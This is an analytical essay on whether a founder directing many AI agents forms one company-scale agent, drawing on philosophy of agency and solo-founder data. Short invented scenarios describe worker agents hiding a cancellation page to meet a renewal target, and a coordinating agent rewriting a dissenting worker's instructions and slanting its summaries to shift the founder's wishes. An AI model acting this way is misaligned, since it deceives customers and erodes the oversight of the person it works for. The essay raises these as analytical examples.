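# One person with many AI systems as a company-scale agent: how to identify and model it

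## What it means for a person and many AI systems to be one agent

A composite agent is a group of agents that an observer can usefully treat as one agent. A company is a familiar example. Newspapers report that a company wants to enter a market or fears a rival, and readers use such sentences to predict what it will do next, although people carry out everything the company does. Until recently, a group that could do a company's work nearly always had many human members. Now one person can direct a dozen or more AI agents, which are AI models that someone has given a role, tools and permission to take actions over many steps. A hybrid group is at least one human and several AI agents working together. Such a group may be one agent or a person with tools. Anyone who has to predict the group, bargain with it or hold somebody to account for what it does needs to know which, because modeling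 the wrong actor gives wrong predictions.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes human-AI "centaurs" as composite actors, including one human directing many AI agents. It cites corporations and states as precedents, which act with a collective agency that no member fully controls. The short essay doesn't explain how to tell a composite actor from a person with good software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of group agents to fully automated corporations, which would have no human members, and leaves the management of mixed human-AI collectives as an open question.

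Evidence on mixed groups of humans and AI systems is thin. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), much of what researchers know about cooperation between humans and AI comes from studies of one person with one machine. Those results may not apply to larger groups. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) assumes that nobody can deduce what a mixed network will do from the behaviour of its humans or its machines alone.

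### An invented business

The following example is invented, but it resembles the one-person companies that founders now run with AI. A founder sells appointment-booking software to small clinics and has no employees. One coordinating AI agent splits the founder's goals into tasks and assigns them to twelve worker agents, which write and test code, answer customers, send invoices and buy advertising. The worker agents run on models from two vendors. One human contractor does occasional work for an hourly fee. Together, the AI agents make about 400 decisions a day, such as granting a refund or accepting a code change, and the founder sees only a small part of them. A registered company holds the bank account.

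Suppose the price of the software goes up. One can say the founder raised it, the coordinating agent did, or the business did. Choosing among these descriptions requires a definition of an agent that does not assume a human body or mind.

### Agents and the intentional stance

The most widely used definition of that sort comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its material make-up and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it is designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts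 that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

One objection to explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is that it works on everything. Dennett noted that we could say a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replied that attributing these desires to the lectern doesn't help an observer predict anything they couldn't already predict. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) encounter the same problem in mathematical form in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. Anything maximises a utility function that gives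 every outcome the same number, so describing it that way makes no prediction that could fail.

Another objection is that agency then depends on the observer. Dennett discussed Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which Martians predict human behaviour particle by particle, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. He argued that they would still miss something real. They would not see, for example, that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and words, all with the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

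The invented business can show this kind of pattern. A large clinic complains, a week before its contract is due for renewal, that the software double-books patients. An observer who knows about the complaint, and knows that the business wants renewals, predicts a repair within the week. The prediction doesn't depend on which of the twelve workers writes the repair or which vendor's model that worker runs on. If predictions like this keep coming true in varied circumstances, the business is an agent by Dennett's standard. The predictions will be coarse, though. Dennett conceded that an observer using the stance can seldom predict a chess player's exact move, but can narrow dozens of legal moves to a few likely ones.

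Jan Kulveit, who researches systems of humans and AIs, defines agents slightly differently in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Daniel Filan. He describes them as systems that the intentional stance describes briefly and efficiently. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" replaces an enormous physical description of the cat. Both versions lead to the same working definition. An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer predicts well by treating it as choosing actions in pursuit of a goal. The bar is low enough that Dennett counted even a thermostat as a degenerate case, so calling a system an agent doesn't imply that it is conscious or has moral standing.

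### When a group is an agent

Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on his 2011 book with Philip Pettit, gives three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be, and it must be able to act on its environment on the basis of both. An ordinary company meets these conditions fairly easily. Its accounts and forecasts represent the world, its strategy and targets set out its goals, and its staff, contracts and money let it act.

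List argues for taking group agency literally because it is needed to explain what some groups do. Economists apply standard models of rational choice to firms, and international relations scholars apply them to states, because they could not otherwise make sense of what firms and states do. If a property is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, that is a provisional reason to think the thing has it. Pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because calling them one explains nothing. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who build something together. They act jointly and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individuals. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as observers need the group-level description to explain what the group does overall.

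For Dennett, to be an agent is to be successfully interpretable as one. List instead treats successful interpretation as good evidence that the three conditions hold, so an investigator would look for them inside the group. In the invented business, the customer database and the notes that the AI agents share could serve as its beliefs, the founder's written targets and the coordinating agent's standing instructions as its goals, and the bank account and the permission to release code as its capacity to act. But these records may not affect what the workers do, and if each worker ignores the shared notes and follows its own instructions, the business has no beliefs.

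Registering a company also does not settle whether a person and their AI systems are one agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal from moral agency, and classes a corporation's legal agency as conventional and its moral agency as contested. Behaving as one agent is different from both. For example, a dormant company with a bank account can own property and owe debts without doing anything we would need goals to explain.

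None of this requires a group mind that floats above the members. In his summary of the 2011 book, List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations. But the route from members to group can be indirect enough to produce a group attitude that no member holds. Suppose that the invented business releases a feature only if the feature works, customers want it and it will pay for itself, and that three workers vote on each condition separately:

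| | It works | Customers want it | It will pay | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Worker 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on each condition | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the business releases a feature that all three workers would have rejected. An observer who predicted the business's decision by asking each worker for a verdict would be wrong.

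### Three separate claims

Someone who says that a founder with AI agents "is a company" may mean any of three things. The first, scale, is that the group has the output, range of functions and continuity of operation that normally require a staffed firm. The second, unity, is that the group behaves as one agent. The third, divergence, is that the group pursues something other than what its human wants.

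Small changes to the invented business show that being one agent is different from operating at the scale of a company. If the twelve workers ran twelve unrelated products, with no shared records and a coordinating agent that only switched them on and off, output could stay at the level of a firm. Yet a model of the whole as one agent would predict nothing that twelve separate models did not. A business with only the founder and two AI agents, which look after one small program, keep shared notes and pick up each other's unfinished work, could be a very good example of a single agent, though it would clearly not be on the scale of a staffed firm.

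Divergence can occur in a business of either size. Suppose the founder wants clinics to be happy with the software and sets the renewal rate as the target. The workers discover that fewer clinics leave when the cancellation page is hard to find, so they hide it. Every worker has done its task, and the group acts quite consistently to keep clinics paying, but the founder is appalled to find this out. With a better target, the same agents at the same scale might have served the founder well.

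Divergence depends on unity in one respect, because only a group that behaves as one agent can have a goal that competes with the founder's. Twelve disconnected workers can also produce results that the founder hates, but no single goal explains those results, and the founder has twelve small problems to fix. Jørgensen and colleagues see a safety problem in the unified case, where simple AI agents inadvertently form a collective agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. Evidence for one claim is often mistaken for evidence for another. A revenue figure, for example, is evidence about scale but not about unity or divergence.

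### The view that there is only a person with tools

On a simpler view, the founder is the only agent in the business, and the AI agents are tools the founder uses, as an accountant uses a spreadsheet. Fourie traces the long history of this view in the debate about corporations. H. D. Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act, and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for what they do. Manuel Velasquez later argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He held that only conscious minds literally have intentions, so a collection of people has them only in an "as-if" sense. Even List allows that some of the weaker AI systems may be just advanced tools.

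Two objections are mixed up here. One concerns what intentions really are. No record of the business's behaviour could settle that, but a behavioural definition of agency doesn't depend on the answer. The intentional stance may predict a system very well whether or not anything in it is conscious. The other objection is that describing the whole business as an agent adds no predictive power, and evidence can test this. If the founder's own beliefs and wishes predict everything the business does, then attributing a goal to the business as a whole adds as little as attributing to the lectern a desire to stay put. A commenter on a 2024 dialogue by Kulveit made a similar objection to modelling a single human mind as several agents, writing that it can be done but that the model is "not doing much useful work".

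The tools-only view gains support if the business stalls within hours of the founder going offline, or if its conduct changes only when, and as soon as, the founder changes their mind. It loses support if the business adapts to events the founder doesn't know about. For example, while the founder is away for two weeks without a phone, a payment provider doubles its fees. The coordinating agent compares the alternatives, the workers rewrite the payment code, and the business changes provider. This change can be predicted from the business's records and targets but not from the founder's beliefs, because the founder had no belief about the new fees.

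A defender may answer that the founder set the targets, so the change of provider is indirectly the founder's own act. That seems right where the targets plainly cover the case. It becomes less convincing as decisions accumulate, at 400 a day, on matters the founder never considered or would have decided differently. Velasquez's premise is also hard to apply here. When a worker grants a refund at three in the morning, no human considers it. Either the action originates in the worker, which is then more than a tool, or it originates in an instruction the founder wrote weeks before and may have forgotten.

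Even if the tools-only view is false, the business may not be a composite agent. The founder, the contractor and the thirteen AI agents might be fifteen separate agents that happen to cooperate, like List's strikers. Such a business could well be a mixed case, in which the founder's views best predict what it builds and charges, and a model of the whole group best predicts its daily operations.

### Relations within a level and between levels

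If the business is a composite agent, its components may be agents too, and it then has two kinds of relation to describe. A 2022 post by Kulveit, announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, called relations between agents at the same level "horizontal" and relations between a composite agent and its parts "vertical". Two workers competing for the same computing budget have a horizontal relation, and so does the business when it negotiates with a payment provider. The business has vertical relations with its own workers, its contractor and its founder. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, handles horizontal relations well, but Kulveit argued that there is no comparably good theory of vertical ones.

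Existing theories only partly describe how a composite agent relates to its members. Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences, by voting for example. It covers only the members' influence on a collective result, which is usually a decision or a contract rather than another agent with its own aims. Models of a market and its traders allow influence in both directions, but Kulveit finds the range of interactions in them too narrow. He cannot use either approach to express a composite that has goals about its own parts, such as a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal. In the 2024 dialogue, he also had no satisfactory answer to what separates a real composite from agents that merely spend time together. His rule of thumb was to ask whether modelling the collective as an agent makes sense. Jørgensen and colleagues have since proposed a formal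 test for this.

In the interview with Filan, Kulveit uses a cult to show what an analysis of conflicting preferences can miss. The members approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions match the cult's goals, so the analysis shows no conflict. Yet the cult seems to have gained agency at its members' expense. Kulveit thinks the relationship between a group and its members can also benefit both, as in a family whose members can do more because they belong to it.

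Something similar could happen in the invented business without anyone intending it. Suppose one worker keeps flagging doubtful invoices, which slows down payment, and the coordinating agent rewrites that worker's instructions until the flags stop. The worker's goals would then match those of the business, and a poll of the workers would find no disagreement. The founder could be influenced too. If the coordinating agent's daily summaries start to feature the kinds of decision the founder tends to approve, the founder may gradually come to want what the business was already doing. Comparing the group's goal with the founder's wishes would then show no difference, because the founder's wishes had changed to match the goal.

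## Measuring whether one person with AI works at the scale of a company

To check the claim about scale, an observer needs to know how much a hybrid group produces, how many of a firm's functions it covers, how long it keeps working while the human is away, and how much of the work it leaves to outside suppliers. Founders and journalists mostly quote revenue, which is only a rough measure of how much the group produces and doesn't measure the other three.

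### Four measures and what they miss

Until 2022, the US Census Bureau assumed that a business above a certain revenue must have employees, and it reclassified any business whose owner said otherwise. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), a post for the payments company Stripe, describes how this assumption began to fail as solo operators in some sectors took in substantial sums without appearing to hire anyone. The bureau raised its thresholds, and the number of high-revenue businesses counted as having no employees rose sharply. Some of the long-run growth in that number therefore comes from the change in thresholds.

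Revenue also includes money that only passes through a business. Value added, which is revenue minus what a business buys from others, is a better measure of output, but few founders publish it. If the invented booking-software business takes in $1.5 million a year and pays $500,000 for advertising, $300,000 for AI models and hosting, and $100,000 to its contractor and its payment provider, it adds $600,000 of value. A shop that resells other people's goods could report the same revenue and add much less.

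One can measure the range of functions by listing the jobs that a staffed competitor would fill, such as development, support, sales, bookkeeping and legal work, and checking who does each of them in the one-person business. A stricter count includes only functions where a paying client would accept the result. This excludes bad work that a plain count would include, such as billing by an AI agent that sends out faulty invoices.

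Round-the-clock sales are weak evidence of continuity, because the booking business's website takes subscriptions at three in the morning whether or not any AI agent is running. The business's response to unusual events, such as a server failure or a letter from the tax office, is more informative. If four of each day's 400 decisions need the founder's approval, a weekend away leaves eight waiting. Whether the business still worked like a staffed firm that weekend depends on how urgent those eight were.

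One person's dependence on outside suppliers is meaningful only in comparison with that of a staffed firm with the same output. An ordinary software company also rents servers, uses a bank and pays a law firm, so the relevant purchases are those that replace work the staffed firm's own employees would do. It also matters whether a single supplier could stop the business by raising a price or closing an account.

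### Polsia and other solo founders

Ben Broca launched Polsia, which offers AI tools to entrepreneurs, in December 2025. According to the Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, a Wall Street Journal report by Te-Ping Chen, Polsia had 10,000 paying customers by July 2026 and was on track for $10 million in revenue that year. Broca had hired nobody. AI tools answer his emails, help write and debug code, handle customers' requests, sign up subscribers and grant refunds.

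Polsia looks like a staffed firm in its revenue and range of functions, but Broca was losing money on many customers' accounts while he paid to run their requests on Claude, because Anthropic charges by usage. During that time, an extra customer could increase both Polsia's revenue and its losses, so anyone who tracked only revenue would have missed the losses. Broca has since switched to free open-source models from China, which suggests that Polsia could replace its model supplier, though a solo business can't replace every supplier it relies on.

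Investors have put $30 million into the company, three times its expected revenue this year. Broca says he has saved millions in salaries by not needing a team of software engineers. That figure is a founder's guess at the cost of a team he never hired, though it's plausible for a software business of this size. Chen doesn't report how long Polsia runs well when Broca is offline, so this case provides no evidence on continuity.

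Claire Vo started ChatPRD in late 2023 as an app that she coded by copying and pasting from ChatGPT. It helps product managers with their documents, has 100,000 users and is on track for a seven-figure profit, which is more informative than a revenue figure. Vo ran the company alone for nine months, as Polsia is still run, and then hired an engineer. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes nine AI agents with separate jobs, such as answering sales inquiries and managing Vo's calendar, but calls Vo the only full-time human employee. The two accounts could both be right if the engineer has left or works part-time.

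Other founders in Chen's report stayed small or stopped. Troy Johnston used AI to code an app that helps people use their credit card benefits, and he makes around $3,000 a month in profit without employees. That is a healthy one-person business, but earning that much doesn't require a company. Johnston also worries that competitors with the same tools can copy the app. Samir Ahmad left Verizon to start a coaching and consulting business, using AI to help with the business plan and marketing. The business petered out within months, and Ahmad has returned to a corporate job. A reporter chose these founders because their stories were interesting, so their cases don't show how common each outcome is.

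### More people start alone, and few reach a company's revenue

Palagashvili's Senate testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), compares applications to start a business in sectors where AI can do much of the work (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) with applications in construction and wholesale trade. From the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, applications without the Census Bureau's signs of near-term hiring rose 26.8% in the AI-exposed sectors and fell 0.4% in the comparison group. Applications from likely employers fell 6.4% in the AI-exposed sectors.

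Other analyses of business applications agree on the direction. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports a Nasdaq analysis in which applications from one-person firms rose more than 20% after early 2025, while those from likely employers stayed largely flat. These studies draw on the same Census series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The economist Guillermo Gallacher found a similar link between AI exposure and new applications, which appeared tentatively in early 2023, faded by early 2024, then returned and grew. Gallacher cannot rule out that other trends in the exposed sectors explain the link.

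Palagashvili calls her results descriptive rather than causal. People may also start a business alone because they can't find a job, and she notes that federal household surveys cannot distinguish people responding to reduced hiring from those pursuing a new opportunity. People also file applications before any trading, so the number of applications doesn't measure scale. A consultant who ends up with no clients counts the same as a founder who ends up with 10,000 customers.

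Chen reports that Stripe found thousands of solo operators on its platform with more than $1 million in revenue. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number above $10 million nearly tripled. Stripe does not attribute all of this growth to AI. A payments company that gains customers will also find more of them above any revenue threshold. Businesses of every kind have also been growing faster on Stripe. Tedeschi and colleagues calculate that new businesses that joined in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1 million within a year than those that joined in 2023. This figure includes businesses with staff, because Stripe cannot tell solo operators from employers when they sign up. The doubling is therefore decent evidence that more solo operators have the revenue of a small company, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

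The typical solo founder has not shared in this growth. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) covers startups that incorporated through Stripe Atlas, a service for setting up companies. Among those with a single founder, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than a year earlier, while top-decile revenue was 19% higher. Top-decile founders now make about 61 times as much as the median founder in those months, up from 34 times four years ago. Carey uses "solo" to mean without a cofounder, so some of these startups may well have employees.

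At 24 months, startups in Carey's data with several founders still had 53% more revenue at the top decile than solo-founded ones, and differences in investor funding didn't explain the gap. Among the very best startups that had raised no outside money, teams led by only 5%, so exceptional individuals may need a cofounder less than most people do.

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new software products. The study compares solo launches with launches by teams of two or more, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. But 97% of the solo products launched after ChatGPT received no update within a year, up from 95.1% before. Teams' share of the daily top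 ten rose from 50% to 53%, with the largest gains among teams of five or more.

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI makes it easier to start but does not replace the varied experience that cofounders bring. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Teams have AI too, so a stable or growing lead over solo founders doesn't show what AI can't do for one person. A team may also get more votes because it has more friends. The data end in July 2025, before anyone could direct AI agents as capable as today's.

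### Firms with AI can be smaller or grow faster

An alternative to counting solo businesses is to ask whether AI reduces the number of people a given business needs. Kim and Koning (2026) studied this in *AI-Native Firms*. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, they found that startups focused on AI tended to have 25% fewer employees among nearly 2,900 startups that went through the accelerator Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024. In the broader sample of venture-backed companies, AI startups were 12% smaller. Chen mentions the study, which Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School co-authored, but attributes the 25% figure to a sample of 50,000 startups.

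Both figures compare startups in the same industry and founding cohort, which matters a great deal because the unadjusted gap is nearly 70%. The average AI startup in the Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers, while the others averaged 42. Even the AI startups were far from being one-person companies, although they had venture capital, access to the best models and good reason to stay small.

Kim and Koning also separate companies whose staff use AI to work faster from companies that build AI into what they sell. Job postings at AI-native firms named tools such as GitHub Copilot about 2.6 times as often as postings elsewhere, but after controlling for other differences, this did not predict a smaller staff. Building AI into the product predicted a staff smaller by roughly ten people. FazeShift, for example, sells software that does invoicing and collections, and its team of ten does work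 for which a conventional vendor would need many more people. Polsia and ChatPRD also build AI into their products. The study offers little support for the invented booking business, because its AI agents do the company's own work and the clinics buy ordinary software. The findings are also correlations, and the startups studied date from 2024 or earlier, when AI agents could do much less.

Among businesses that already have a payroll, AI adoption has been associated with more hiring. *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026), from the payroll company Gusto, followed 1,593 small businesses that used generative AI and 669 that knew about it but hadn't adopted it. Starting from the quarter before adoption, the study compared each adopter's headcount with that of businesses that had not yet adopted AI or never did. After a year, adopters had about 7% more staff. The difference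 was about 10% for businesses with fewer than ten employees, but the study found no effect for those with 10 to 24. Headcounts in the two groups had moved in parallel before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible. But owners chose whether to adopt, and those who planned to expand may well have been more likely to try AI.

The new employees were mostly people who serve customers directly, such as therapists, teachers and cooks. A clinic that saves time on paperwork can see more patients only if it has staff to treat them. A software business has much less work of that kind. Gusto's sample also leaves out founders who never hire anyone, because it includes only businesses with a payroll history. Gusto's result and Kim and Koning's can therefore both be right. Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, a separate comparison of new firms, found that startups founded in 2024 in AI-enabled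 industries had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023.

Solo founders are also not the typical heavy users of AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that firms with employees adopt AI more than firms without them at every level of revenue. Some solo founders also work alone only temporarily. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) reports that startups with a single founder tend to hire their first employee sooner. For these founders, working alone with AI may be a longer first stage of an ordinary company. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) also raises the possibility that hiring happens later.

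### Direct tests of what AI agents can do

Business data reflect the talent, money and luck of founders as well as the abilities of AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) isolates the AI's abilities by giving agents real freelance projects to complete on their own. Its 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each one, in a median of 11.5 hours and for a median price of $200. The agent receives the same brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

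In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. At the prices the professionals had charged, it earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. Evaluators found that 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model. Solo founders now have far better help than the founders in most of the business data above, so studies that end in 2024 or 2025 probably understate what one person can do today.

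An automation rate of 41.3% can mislead in either direction. If a product launch needs five such projects and the agent's chances on each are independent, the agent would complete all five without help only about 1% of the time. A founder can, however, reject bad work and ask for another attempt, which takes some attention. The projects also include a lot of 3D design and animation, which few software businesses need, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents already did well on text and simple code in 2025.

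Even a perfect score on the index would leave much of a company's work untested. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A company has to find out what customers want, coordinate several jobs at once and keep going for months. Success on separate projects with complete instructions is only indirect evidence of being able to do these things.

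Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem tests coordination more directly. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published its first complete computer-checkable proof. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One person therefore directed as many agents as a small firm has employees on a long and intricate job.

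However, the conditions were unusually favorable for that one person. Software checks every step of such a proof, so the researcher could know a step was right without reading it. Some business tasks come close, since a programmer can write tests that code must pass, but no program can confirm that a refund was wise or that an advertisement will sell. The job also had a fixed end and no customers. It is strong evidence about output but little evidence about whether a group could keep a business running for a year.

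### What one person covers and what comes from outside

One person with AI agents can now do most of the daily work of a small software company. The table below lists the functions, using the businesses described above and two kinds of outside help, contractors and online platforms.

| Function | Who does it in a solo business | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing software | AI agents, under the founder's direction | AI models and computing |
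| Customer support and refunds | AI agents | Little beyond the models |
| Sales and marketing | AI agents answer inquiries and help run campaigns | Marketplaces and social networks that supply customers; designers |
| Finance and legal work | Founder and AI agents | Payment services, bookkeepers, legal documents |
| Funding | Founder, from savings or sales | Investors, in Polsia's case |
| Choice of product, reputation and contacts | Founder | Advisers, for some founders |

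Many solo businesses pay other people for part of the work. *Not So Solo* (Bowen, 2026) estimates from Gusto's payment records and linked bank data that 43.5% of US businesses without employees paid at least one contractor in 2025. Most of those paid two or more, and 13% paid ten or more. Creative work such as graphic design was the most common, at 27.2%, followed by business and financial work at 14%. Among owners with contractors, the typical one spent about 10% of revenue on them, but about a quarter spent more than 25%. Gusto sells payment services, so its solo customers may well use more contractors than average. The estimate also covers solo businesses of every kind, including estate agents whose contractors do the selling. A founder with twelve AI agents may need fewer designers and bookkeepers than these figures suggest, but nobody has published a comparison between such founders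 and other solo owners.

Some founders depend more on platforms than on contractors. Under30CEO, summarising CNBC's reporting, describes Alex Willen, who runs around twelve e-commerce brands without staff and expects $2.5 million to $3 million in sales this year, about 80% of it through Amazon. If Amazon suspended the account, most of the business would stop, however well the AI agents worked. Willen has used AI to reduce this dependence a little, by rebuilding one brand's neglected online shop and advertising it. The shop's share of that brand's sales rose from about 1% to roughly 30% in a recent month. Willen's dependence on Amazon means that sales of $3 million overstate how much of a company Willen and the AI tools have replaced. It doesn't by itself show that Willen operates below company scale, because a staffed retailer could depend on Amazon just as much.

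Some of what a company needs comes from the founder and predates the AI. Vo says that her professional network and credibility were key, and that people overestimate how easy AI makes it and underestimate how much she did herself. A newcomer with the same nine agents would nominally cover the same functions but might find few customers. There is even less evidence about continuity. None of these founders has published a log of how their business ran during a month without them, though any of them could produce one.

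## Deciding which people and AI systems belong to the agent

The boundary of a composite agent separates the people, AI agents and resources that count as part of it from everything else. Measures of scale depend on where an observer draws this boundary. The invented booking business adds $600,000 of value a year if its AI models and hosting come from outsiders. If the vendors' models and servers count as part of the business, the $300,000 it pays for them stays inside the boundary, and value added rises to as much as $900,000. An observer also needs to draw the boundary before testing whether the group behaves as one agent, because it determines whose behaviour the test covers.

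### Five criteria applied to one business

Control is a practical first criterion for deciding what belongs to the agent. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* accepts that humans, AI systems and organisations can together form a single economic actor. Within it, a principal, the party on whose behalf another party acts, sets the direction by choosing a goal and sets limits by choosing the AI system, the tools it can use and the actions it may take. By the control criterion, a component belongs to the agent if somebody in the group can set its goal and limits and can replace it. The founder can rewrite an AI worker's instructions and change its model, so the workers belong to the agent.

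Workers that run on somebody else's computers can still belong to the agent. Burgess (2018), in *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, separates units that contain their own intentions from units that take them from a source elsewhere, and a worker in a distant data centre can take all its instructions from the founder. The contractor is a harder case, because the founder can end the contract at any time but can give instructions only within the agreed job. The founder can replace the payment platform but can't direct it. The founder and the vendors share control over the models, since the founder writes the instructions and the vendors decide what the models can do and when to withdraw them.

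Another approach is to follow the information. Components of one agent usually exchange more with each other than with outsiders, so an observer can look for the place where the traffic thins out. The Markov blanket makes this idea exact. It is a set of variables that screens the inside from the outside: once an observer knows the state of the blanket, facts about the outside add nothing to a prediction of the inside. If I is the state of the inside, B the blanket and O everything outside, then

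P(I | B, O) = P(I | B).

A clinic's emails to the support worker belong to such a blanket. Once the observer knows what the clinic wrote, it doesn't help to know how annoyed the receptionist was while writing it.

Almost any collection of variables has a Markov blanket, even a single worker, so finding one does little to show where the agent's boundary is. A good boundary has a small blanket. Suppose the contractor spends March redesigning the software, and reads and adds to the workers' shared notes every hour. A blanket that left the contractor outside would have to contain most of those notes. If the contractor only sends two invoices in April, a very small blanket is enough. A small blanket also screens off the payment platform, because its messages take a few fixed forms, such as "payment failed". Simply counting messages would place the platform further inside the agent than the founder,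 because it exchanges more messages with the workers in a day than the founder does in a month. No small blanket separates a worker from the model it runs on, because everything the worker reads or writes passes through that model.

If the boundary is drawn by objective, the agent includes every person and AI system working towards the same goal. The contractor falls outside because they want the fee and would do the same job for a rival. The payment platform does too, because although it earns more when the business sells more, it would freeze the account at the first sign of fraud. A worker that had drifted away from the founder's targets would also be excluded, even if it shared a server with all the others. This criterion is somewhat circular, because an observer usually infers a group's goal from its behaviour, which requires already knowing who is in the group.

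Ownership is easier to check, and ownership and control are central to economists' theories of the firm. The registered company owns the code, the customer database and the money in the bank, but rents the models. The payment platform belongs to its own shareholders, although it always holds a few days of the company's takings. But nobody owns the founder or the contractor, so we can't use ownership to decide which people belong to the agent.

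The company is legally responsible for its contracts with clinics. The founder may also be personally liable for wrongs they ordered, and the contractor for wrongs they committed. The thirteen AI agents cannot have legal obligations, but they make nearly all of the 400 daily decisions, so a study of only the legally responsible parties would miss most of what the business does.

| Criterion | Contractor | Vendors' models | Payment platform |
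|---|---|---|---|
| The founder can direct and replace it | Partly inside | Mostly inside | Outside: replaceable, but takes no instructions |
| Information flows densely | Inside during a project, outside afterwards | Inside | Inside by number of messages, outside by Markov blanket |
| It shares the objective | Outside | Inside while the workers follow the founder's targets | Outside |
| The company owns it | No answer for people | Outside | Outside, apart from the company's money |
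| It answers in law for the business | Outside | Outside, though the company answers for their actions | Outside |

The best boundary depends on what the observer wants to know. To predict how often the booking software will fail, it makes sense to include the vendors' models and the payment platform, because a fault in either can stop the service. To predict how hard the business will bargain over payment fees, the observer has to leave the platform out, because it is the other party in the negotiation.

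### Why some boundaries are better than others

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that measuring a system's agency always requires choices of this kind. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer has to make a choice about each property before measuring agency, and that the four choices together make up a reference frame.

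In Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network can take in the whole network or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the best available policy can change with the choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model. If a model of the booking business contains only the founder's targets and the price, the founder will look like the source of a price rise. If the model also contains the coordinating agent's calculations, the coordinating agent may look like the source instead.

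Goals and adaptation raise the same issue. As with Dennett's lectern, the observer needs a rule to exclude empty goals, such as a broken thermostat's "goal" of always setting the room to 20°C. A program that gives a fixed response to each input adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the program's rules counts.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of boundary arbitrary, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Most boundaries could still be implausible. An observer could draw one around four of the twelve workers, the payment platform's fraud team and a receptionist at one clinic, but no goal attributed to that group would predict what it does next.

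Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward through a moving train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, but 60 km/h would be wrong in either frame. Likewise, once an observer has fixed a boundary and a standard for goals, the behaviour of the business determines whether it meets that standard.

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. They leave that rule to later work and describe their argument as philosophical rather than a formal proof. In the booking business, one could draw two boundaries around the agent, use each to predict a month of behaviour, and keep the one that predicts better. A behavioural test of unity works in roughly this way.

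### Why AI agents are hard to count

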